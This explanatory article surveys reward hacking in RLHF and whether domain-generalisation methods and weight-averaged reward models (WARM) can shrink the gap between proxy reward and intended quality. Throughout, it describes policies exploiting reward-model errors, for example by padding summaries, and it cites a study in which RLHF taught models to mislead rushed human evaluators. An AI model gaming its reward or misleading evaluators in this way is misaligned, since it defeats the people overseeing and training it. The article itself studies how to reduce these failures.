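# Using domain-generalisation methods to reduce proxy-reward gaps in language-model training

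## Learned rewards, training domains and the gap between proxy and intent

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on very large amounts of text, then usually train it further to make its responses useful. No formula measures usefulness, so the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), learns a measure from people's choices between pairs of responses. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and can then score any response. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. In this last stage, the language model is called the policy, which means a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

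The intended objective is what the designers want from the model, and the reward model's score, called the proxy reward, only approximates it. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended objective. Domain generalisation is an older line of machine-learning research, much of it on image recognition, about building predictors that keep working on kinds of data absent from their training. Researchers have tried these methods on reward models because reward models are predictors, and a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of text for them to score.

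### Learning a score from comparisons

Summarisation was one of the first tasks to which researchers applied the whole procedure at scale. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed hired labellers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They released 64,832 such comparisons. Their reward model was a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number.

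The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. The model assumes that

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all comparisons.

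Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate preference data with two answers to the question of who is president of South Africa. One just names Jacob Zuma. The other, which the labeller preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. If a half-trained reward model scores the preferred answer 2.0 and the other 1.0, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is σ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27, the loss would be 1.31, and the gradient on the score difference would be almost three times as large. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same loss as 2 and 1. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons identify only differences between scores, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

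The preferred answer is also much longer than the other, and the label used in training does not record whether it was preferred for the correct name, the cautious advice or the extra words.

### Optimising against the score

The policy starts as a copy of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually one that has already learned to imitate good responses. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

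$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, as the average of $\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$ over the policy's own responses. If training has made a response 20 times more likely, the log ratio is 3.0, and with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.3 points of reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training code spreads this penalty over the tokens and adds the reward model's score once, at the end of the response. Stiennon and colleagues included the term to stop the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering and to keep responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

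The objective has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If two responses start out equally likely and score 2 and 1, the policy with β = 1 chooses the first 2.7 times as often as the second. With β = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, even if the one-point difference is a reward-model error. Real training only approaches this solution, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

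Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without training the policy. The system draws N responses from the starting model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. This too shifts the distribution of outputs, by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Researchers like the method because it is simple and because they can control the amount of optimisation by changing N. However, KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation.

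### The proxy-reward gap and its stand-ins

Let $\tilde r$ be the proxy reward and $r^*$ the score that the intended objective would give. The proxy-reward gap of a policy is

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*(x,y)].$$

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" for each response. Its average over a policy's responses is the same quantity as the gap discussed here, with the opposite sign. The zero point of a learned score is arbitrary, so the two terms first need a common scale. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average was zero.

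A gap between the proxy and the true reward does harm when the error is largest on the responses that optimisation favours, so that the gap grows as training goes on. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case of a harmless gap, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy ranks every pair of responses correctly, so best-of-N under it cannot make the true reward decline.

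Nobody can compute $r^*$, so experiments use a substitute. The cheapest is a gold reward, a reward model that the policy never trains on. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then scored the optimised responses with both the gold model and the proxies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still used this design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The design provides unlimited labels and a known ground truth. But, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged, it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warned that reward models tend to resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, padding will register as improvement.

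A second substitute is an AI judge, a language model that reads two responses and picks one. Studies usually report its verdicts as a win rate against the starting model. Earlier studies found that judges favour longer answers more than people do, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that they also favour responses from their own model family. Judges have improved in some respects. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested several kinds of judge for nine known biases and found that language-model judges of 2026 hardly change their verdict when the two answers swap places. The much cheaper "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing text, did worse. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

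Human judges are the closest to the intended objective and the most expensive, but they also miss errors, especially when rushed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage, where the correct answer was on record. After RLHF against a reward model trained on general chat preferences, the evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, although correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Quick human approval is therefore also a proxy, and its gap from the intended objective can widen while a policy's reward and human ratings both rise.

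### The rise-and-fall curve

The typical result of pushing hard on a learned reward is a curve with a hump: proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward rises, peaks and falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw it in 2020 with human judges. Light optimisation improved the summaries, and under the heaviest the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. Gao and colleagues then measured the shape. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, gold reward followed

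$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The first term is the early gain and the second bends the curve down. For best-of-N the peak lies at $d = a/2b$. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, that is a KL of 6.25, or N of about 1,400, and every further sample makes the chosen response worse on average. The authors fixed the best-of-N formula on data up to N = 1,000 and then checked that it held up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, which means a later and higher peak.

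The pattern can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using win rates from an AI judge in place of gold reward. The decline can be steep. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with plain PPO, and the proxy reward rose while the model's performance according to an AI judge collapsed. On a standard set of instructions, the final policy beat its own starting point in fewer than 1% of comparisons, and its responses were more than twice as long. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis in which true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the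 conditions.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty acted like early stopping because gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. They cautioned that this might be sensitive to training settings. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1, proxy reward fell and win rate rose, which is consistent with the policy stopping nearer the peak of gold reward. More data raises that peak slowly. Aouad and colleagues found that the best attainable gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that increases by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. These findings leave room for a method that learns a more robust reward from the comparisons a developer already has.

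### Domains and ordinary training

*Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines a domain as a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs and labels. Some researchers call this an "environment". For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is which response was preferred. One team's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts form a domain. Replacing the posts with news articles, or using summaries from a different model, gives another domain. Two domains can differ in which inputs occur, $P(X)$, or in which response labellers prefer for a given input, $P(Y|X)$, as when two groups of labellers have different tastes. Any such difference between the training data and the data on which people use the model is a distribution shift.

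Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation in the literature, pools all the examples and minimises their average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \ell_\theta\big(x_i^{(k)}, y_i^{(k)}\big),$$

with $K$ domains, $n_k$ examples in domain $k$ and $n$ in total. The domain labels play no part. A regularity that lowers the average will find its way into the model even if it holds only in the largest domain.

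Domain generalisation has the harder goal of training on the $K$ source domains to minimise error on a new target domain, with no data from that domain available. The problem dates from 2011 and came from medicine, where a program that classifies cells in blood samples has to work on the next patient without retraining. Performance can drop drastically on a new domain. Zhou and colleagues cite a classifier for pictures of people that was 99.6% accurate on the image collection it was trained on and 11.8% accurate on another. The standard test is to leave one domain out of training and measure performance on it.

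Domain adaptation, unlike domain generalisation, allows access to the target domain. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines adaptation as fitting a model to a known target domain, typically with unlabelled data from it. Suppose a team has labelled Reddit summaries and wants a reward model for news. Adding unlabelled news summaries to the training data would be adaptation, while training without any news data would be generalisation. In RLHF, it is easy to move from generalisation to adaptation, because the policy's own responses halfway through training are unlabelled samples of exactly what the reward model must score next, and they take almost no effort to collect. A method that uses them has an advantage over one that uses only the original comparisons, so the two should be reported separately.

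Zhou and colleagues report in their survey that, with larger networks and a thorough search over training settings, ordinary training often did about as well as methods designed for domain generalisation. A new method for reward models therefore has to beat carefully tuned ordinary training. Choosing the new method's settings with data from the test domain can also distort the result.

### Spurious features and the long summary

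A spurious feature is a property that correlates with preferred responses in the data but does not make them better. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a feature as spurious on a given distribution if its value does not change the expected true reward once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the distribution and on which other features are listed. For example, longer summaries often cover more of the post, so length may add nothing once coverage is listed, but it looks like a real cause of quality if coverage is left out. Other features are easier to dismiss, such as the paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text counted in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026).

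Stiennon and colleagues found this kind of dependence in their summariser. They had people make small edits to improve summaries, then looked at the edits that also shortened them. Other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The project's policies also wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for part, though not most, of their advantage over the human-written ones.

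A simplified example shows how optimisation can exploit such a reward. Suppose the reward model has learned to give one point for each main point a summary covers, plus 0.05 for each word. A 30-word summary with three main points scores 4.5, and a 45-word summary with four scores 6.25. This ranking is correct, and the reward model appears accurate as long as the test pairs look like this. But if the policy then produces a 120-word summary that covers the same four points with a good deal of repetition, it scores 10, even though any reader would prefer the 45-word summary.

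Suppose also that the comparisons come from three domains. The longer summary wins 70% of the time for Reddit posts, 65% for news and 40% for handover notes between hospital shifts, where readers want brevity. If Reddit and news supply most of the data, ordinary training will still put a positive weight on length. The result for handover notes is evidence that length is not what makes a summary good. Some methods use such differences between domains, for instance by adding an invariance penalty, which increases the training loss when the reward model's predictions or losses change with the domain. A team with only Reddit data cannot compare domains in this way. It must itself identify length as the problem, or use a method that needs no domain labels, such as averaging the weights of several reward models.

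Some current reward models penalise length instead of favouring it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took correct answers to school mathematics problems, about 171 words long on average, and had a language model stretch them to about 477. An older reward model favoured the stretched versions. Several leading newer ones, trained on data that their developers had curated against wordiness, gave them lower scores, sometimes below those of wrong answers. These newer models have the opposite bias to the summariser's, so subtracting credit for length would make it worse.

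A remedy can succeed on this example in three ways. The reward model may become more accurate on new data, picking the better of two news summaries more often. It may depend less on a known bias, so that its score changes less when someone pads a summary. Or a policy trained against it may write better summaries. The first two are easy to measure on a fixed set of test responses, and most papers report at least one of them. Measuring the third requires an optimised policy, and Lamparth and colleagues stress that such a policy's responses follow a different distribution from the test set. In the simplified example, a test set without 120-word summaries would never have shown the fault.

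## Whether reward hacking is a problem of distribution shift

The case for using domain-generalisation methods on reward models treats reward hacking as a failure on unfamiliar data. It has four premises:

1. Reward models make more errors on responses unlike their training data.
2. Optimisation moves the policy towards such responses.
3. The errors come largely from features whose link to quality changes from one domain to another.
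4. Domain-generalisation methods make a model rely less on such features.

If all four premises hold, a reward model trained with these methods should make fewer errors on the responses of an optimised policy, and the proxy-reward gap should shrink. The evidence for the first is good. The second is true but understates the difficulty, the third covers only some of the errors, and researchers have disputed the fourth since 2020.

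### Errors on unfamiliar responses

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, distinguish two ways comparisons can differ from the training data. In a prompt shift, the prompts change, for instance from Reddit posts to news articles. In a response shift, the prompts stay the same but a different model writes the responses, which happens in RLHF every time training updates the policy. The team trained reward models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on one of three sets of comparisons and tested them on five other sets. Accuracy fell on the new data for all three language models they started from.

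Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the trained policy still implies a reward for each response, $\beta\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$. In experiments on familiar data, this implicit reward did about as well as a separate reward model, which did better in 52% of experiments. On new data, the separate model did better in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward lost 3% accuracy on average and up to 7%.

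Lin and colleagues then used each kind of reward to label fresh responses for two more rounds of training a 2-billion-parameter policy. The policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4, as scored by an AI judge, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward. The more robust reward led to the better policy, as the argument predicts, even though the two were about equally accurate on familiar data. But the implicit reward may instead have done worse because it came from the policy in training and so provided less new information.

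### A shift that the optimiser chooses

In domain generalisation, the new domain does not depend on the model. News articles stay the same when someone retrains a reward model on Reddit posts. In RLHF the test distribution depends on the reward model's own errors. Write the proxy reward as $\tilde r = r^* + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective then becomes

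$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{\varepsilon(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The last factor makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer, so most of the rating errors in the policy's samples are overestimates. If the developers fix one fault in the reward, further training shifts the policy towards responses that exploit another.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a reward function a proxy if it has a correlation $\rho > 0$ with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the starting model. A proxy can therefore be wrong by any amount on behaviour that the base policy hardly ever shows. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because it excludes a policy whose true reward has peaked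 and begun to fall but is still higher than the base policy's.

One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which the true objective is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive as people do, the two are correlated. A policy trained to maximise average speed uses its cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so data on human driving would not have shown the fault. Optimising the proxy broke the correlation in all five environments they tried. In their RLHF experiment, gold reward fell from 16.37 for the starting model to 9.16 after training without a penalty. With the best KL penalty they found, it ended slightly above the starting model's, at 16.81.

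They also prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Let $\tilde\Delta$ and $\Delta^*$ be the policy's gains over the base policy in proxy and true reward, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma^*$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta^*}{\sigma^*} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\tilde\Delta}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where χ² is a divergence that, compared with KL, puts a much heavier penalty on making rare responses common. Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the proxy scores follow a normal distribution. Best-of-16 sampling raises the proxy by 1.77 standard deviations and has a χ² of 7.3, so true reward must rise by at least 0.19 standard deviations. For best-of-25 the figures are 1.97 and 11.8, the bound is below zero, and the guarantee is gone. Many proxies would do far better than this, but a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary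 responses does not ensure it. Later work trains the policy for the worst case over all proxies with a given correlation.

An invented example shows how errors too rare to matter in a test can determine which response is selected. Suppose the true quality of responses follows a standard normal distribution. Reward model A gives 999 responses in 1,000 a score equal to their true quality and gives the remaining one, whose true quality is 0, a score of 10. Reward model B makes a small, normally distributed error on every response, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Both models' scores have a correlation of 0.95 with true quality. On random pairs, A picks the better response 99.9% of the time and B only 90%. The table gives the average true quality of the response that each model selects.

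| Samples (N) | A: rare large errors | B: small errors everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 2.39 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 3.67 |

With 1,000 samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one is faulty, in which case A always selects a faulty one. A test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two faulty responses and probably one wrong ranking. Anyone choosing between these reward models by accuracy would choose A.

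Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the starting model, and no more true reward than that model. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Suppose that probability is $t^{-3}$. A policy that raises the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand gains at least one point of average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. Raising the chance of an error above a million from $10^{-18}$ to one in a million gives the same gain at a KL divergence of about 0.00003. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty increases true reward without limit, provided that quality itself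 has no upper limit.

These theorems show that the bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found scores that looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores under the larger model. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and gained less than 0.03 points of reward. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain the rise-and-fall curve in models like these.

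The paper suggests that the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the response. In its example, the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right, but makes normally distributed errors with a mean of zero on responses whose true quality is between −1 and 1. Under strong selection, almost every chosen response is a mediocre one that the reward model has overrated, so average quality cannot rise above 1. Padded summaries fit this pattern if the reward model mainly overrates mediocre text.

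A domain-generalisation method therefore has to reduce the reward model's overrating of responses that the optimiser can find, and higher average accuracy on a new test set is weak evidence that it does. The evidence is stronger when optimisation is light, because the policy's responses then stay close to ordinary ones. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them, as in the iterated training that Wolf and colleagues studied.

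### Errors that a change of domain does not reveal

Comparing domains can expose a misleading feature only if its correlation with the labels differs between them. In the summary example, length predicted labellers' preferences for summaries of Reddit posts and news but not of hospital handover notes. Suppose labellers in all three domains also prefer the more confident summary 65% of the time, whether or not it is correct. Because this preference is the same in every domain, an invariance penalty would not remove it. The penalty might even increase the weight on confidence, as the most stable predictor available. Testing on a held-out domain would not help either, since its labels contain the same mistake. Wen and colleagues detected the mistakes of time-pressed evaluators in their experiment only because the correct answers were on record. Experiments with a gold reward model leave out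 this kind of error, so they may make domain-generalisation methods look more useful than they would be with human labels.

Chance is another source of error. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies responses that appear only a few times in the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is one point lower still wins 27% of comparisons, so a poor response that appears once may well be labelled "preferred". The paper constructs a problem with three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1, in which most of the data concerns the best response. With a probability of at least 10%, DPO and several related methods end up with a true reward more than 0.15 below that of the best policy available to them, however large the dataset. This can happen even when the policy stays close to the starting model. These errors occur where data is sparse, consistent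 with the first premise, but they come from chance labels rather than a misleading feature, so an invariance penalty cannot detect them. Averaging several models is more likely to reduce them.

In other cases the link between a feature and preference changes because people want different things. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as subjective and varying between annotators. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, analyse problems in which the best prediction for the same input depends on the domain. They prove that a model that ignores the domain does worse on these problems than one that receives information about it, such as a description of the annotator. Their lower bound on this gap is the informed model's margin of confidence, averaged over the cases where the two models disagree.

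In the summary example, suppose that the three domains are equally common and that length is the only feature of the summaries available to a model. The longer summary wins 70%, 65% and 40% of the time. Pooled training predicts that the longer one always wins and is wrong in 41.7% of cases. A model that is also given the domain predicts that the shorter one wins for handover notes, and is wrong in 35%. The 6.7-point difference comes entirely from handover notes, which make up a third of cases and where the error rate falls from 60% to 40%. A model that ignores length can only guess and is wrong half the time. If hospital staff really need short notes, length is not a spurious feature there, and removing it from the reward discards something the designers want.

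Domain-generalisation methods are thus aimed at only part of a reward model's error, and these studies do not measure how large that part is.

### DomainBed and its successors

Even for errors that do come from unstable features, the methods help only if they beat ordinary training. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, a common testbed for such comparisons, and used it to test ordinary training and eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, holding out one domain at a time. Every method used the same network architectures and the same number of random trials to choose its settings, and the study trained 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains. The best specialised method, CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of a network's internal features across domains, averaged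 67.2%. Invariant risk minimisation, which seeks features for which the same classifier is best in every domain, averaged 66.0%, and a method that gives more weight to domains with larger errors averaged 65.5%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed to a larger network, stronger image augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data.

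*ERM++* (2023) later strengthened the ordinary-training baseline further. Zhu and colleagues quote its conclusion that this improved version outperformed all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. Some papers from 2025 report larger gains for new methods. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) improves on ordinary training from 44.0% to 47.5% on one DomainBed dataset and from 47.8% to 53.7% on another. But its method makes no explicit use of domain labels, so these gains are not evidence that comparing domains helps.

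*Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) reports average scores over five datasets of 64.2% for ordinary training, 64.5% for CORAL and 66.9% for SWAD, a weight-averaging method. Ordinary training of a different network, with 86 million parameters, reached 72.2%, so the choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. The two papers list identical scores for ordinary training on the four comparable datasets, which suggests that they reused published figures instead of tuning the baseline again.

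In the largest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. They concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains, though their results are more mixed. In diagnosing motor faults, the best method reached 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ordinary training. But the method that scored best on kitchen videos with sound, about five points above ordinary training, came last on motor faults. In sentiment analysis, the only task with text, the best method gained one point and four of the eight methods did worse than ordinary training. *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (September 2026), a study of speech recordings, also found no consistent benefit from two methods that make a network's features similar across domains.

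All these studies tested classifiers, and there is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about spurious features from them. Zhu and colleagues point out that in the standard image benchmarks one classifier can do well in every domain, which explains why pooling the data is hard to beat. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that popular benchmarks leave out the shifts that make spurious features harmful, so a model can rely on these features without losing accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages can also hide the harm. Accuracy on familiar and new data can rise together over a whole dataset even when spurious features reduce accuracy on some groups of examples within it.

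Pretraining also makes the benchmarks easier. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* removed images in the style of the test sets from the training data of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, and found that such images explained much of its apparent robustness. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) found that every method it evaluated performed poorly on test data that did not fit what the network had learned in pretraining. Reward models also start from networks pretrained on web text. That may help them score news summaries, but probably helps less with the odd responses a heavily optimised policy produces.

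One DomainBed dataset does contain a harmful shift. In Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, the relation between colour and label differs between domains. Invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings using data from the training domains. The scores were 70.2% and 58.5% when they used data from the test domain instead. The method could reduce reliance on colour, but validation on the training domains did not identify the settings that achieved it. A team tuning an invariance penalty for a reward model faces the same difficulty. If longer answers usually win in its validation comparisons, the most accurate setting will tend to be one that still rewards length. Comparisons of an optimised policy's responses would be a better guide, but a team that uses them is doing domain adaptation rather than domain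 generalisation.

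## Averaging the weights of several reward models

Weight averaging needs no domain labels and adds no penalty to the training loss, so a developer can try it without first solving that tuning problem. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, then averages each parameter across them to get a single network. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), short for "weight averaged reward models", introduced this method for reward models. It aimed to keep the reward reliable as the policy's responses drift away from the training data, and when labels are noisy. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, for example, labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

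### The procedure

WARM has three steps:

1. Every reward model starts from the same network. Ramé and colleagues took a language model that had already learned to imitate good summaries and added an output layer that returns a score. They first trained this layer alone, with the rest of the network frozen, and gave every run the same copy of it.
2. The developer trains $M$ reward models with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, varying the training settings slightly. The runs end with parameters $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$.
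3. The developer computes $\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$ and uses the network with these parameters as the proxy reward.

The averaged network is the same size as each of the reward models it combines, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with one of them. Training the $M$ models takes $M$ times as much compute as training one, but the runs can proceed in parallel without exchanging data.

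The averaged models have to differ, since averaging identical networks changes nothing. In WARM, the training runs use different orderings of the comparisons, learning rates that vary by up to a factor of ten, and two rates of dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. An optional method called Baklava also starts the runs from different checkpoints, which are copies of the language model saved during its earlier training. Ramé and colleagues also tried a version that needs less compute, averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run. This helped less, apparently because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar.

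### Why the members must share their pre-training

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a useless one. Suppose a reward model has two internal units. The first measures how much of the post a summary covers, the second measures repetition, and the score is the first minus the second. Another network computes the same score with the units in the opposite order. In the averaged network, both units measure the mean of coverage and repetition, and each unit's output weight is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero, so every summary scores zero.

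When training starts from random values, nothing fixes which unit does which job. Networks fine-tuned from one pre-trained network inherit its arrangement of units and usually change it only a little. The property that then makes averaging possible is linear mode connectivity. Ramé and colleagues define it by the condition that, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{Acc}\big(r_{(1-\lambda)\phi_1+\lambda\phi_2}\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(r_{\phi_1}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(r_{\phi_2}),$$

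where Acc is the share of test comparisons that a reward model ranks correctly. If two reward models are 75% and 76% accurate, the network halfway between them must reach at least 75.5%. This held for the pairs of reward models that Ramé and colleagues tested, and networks near the middle did better than either end.

Linear mode connectivity is an empirical finding, and no theorem guarantees it for a new set of runs. Earlier work on image classifiers found that it fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights. The shared output layer in the first step of WARM helps preserve it. A random output layer would cause large, arbitrary updates to the rest of the network early in training, which could push the runs apart.

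The idea of averaging separately fine-tuned networks comes from image recognition. Developers who search for good training settings usually train many networks and discard all but the best. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged the weights of such networks, which improved accuracy without slowing the final network. In the same year, Ramé and colleagues applied the idea to domain generalisation in a method called diverse weight averaging (DiWA). They argued that much of the error on a new domain is variance, the part that changes between training runs, and that averaging removes more of it when the runs are more diverse.

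### Averaging predictions instead

The older alternative, prediction ensembling, keeps all $M$ networks and averages their scores for each response. The networks do not need to share their pre-training or even their architecture, but ensembling takes more memory and computation. At two bytes per parameter, six reward models with 7 billion parameters each occupy 84 gigabytes, compared with 14 for their weight average, and all six must score every response the policy produces.

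An ensemble also shows where its members disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested two cautious rules that use this disagreement, alongside the plain mean. One takes the lowest score any member gives, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Suppose three reward models give a padded summary 9, 9 and 3 points and a concise one 6, 6 and 6. The mean favours the padded summary, by 7 to 6, but the lowest-score rule favours the concise one, by 6 to 3. Neither cautious rule can be used with an averaged network, because it returns only one score.

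Later papers differ on how much the caution helps. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe Coste and colleagues' gains from the plain mean as limited. Ramé and colleagues cite *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that the plain mean often does about as well as more complex rules. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, and Fu and colleagues point to errors that the ensemble members share.

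A standard formula shows why shared errors matter so much. If each member's error has variance $v$ and any two members' errors have correlation $c$, the variance of the mean is

$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{M}\right).$$

With $c = 0.8$, six members reduce the variance by only 17%, and the reduction cannot exceed 20% however many members are used. Averaging does not remove any bias that all members share. Reward models that start from the same pre-trained network and train on the same comparisons probably have highly correlated errors. An ensemble can lower the correlation by including networks with different pre-training, but weight averaging cannot combine such networks.

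Averaging the weights of reward models gives nearly the same result as averaging their predictions when the weights are close together. Near a common point, a network's score is approximately linear in its parameters, so the score from the averaged weights is close to the average of the individual scores. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this with correctly labelled training data, where the two methods had almost the same accuracy. Weight averaging can therefore provide most of an ensemble's variance reduction while requiring only one network to be run.

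### Features that only some runs learn

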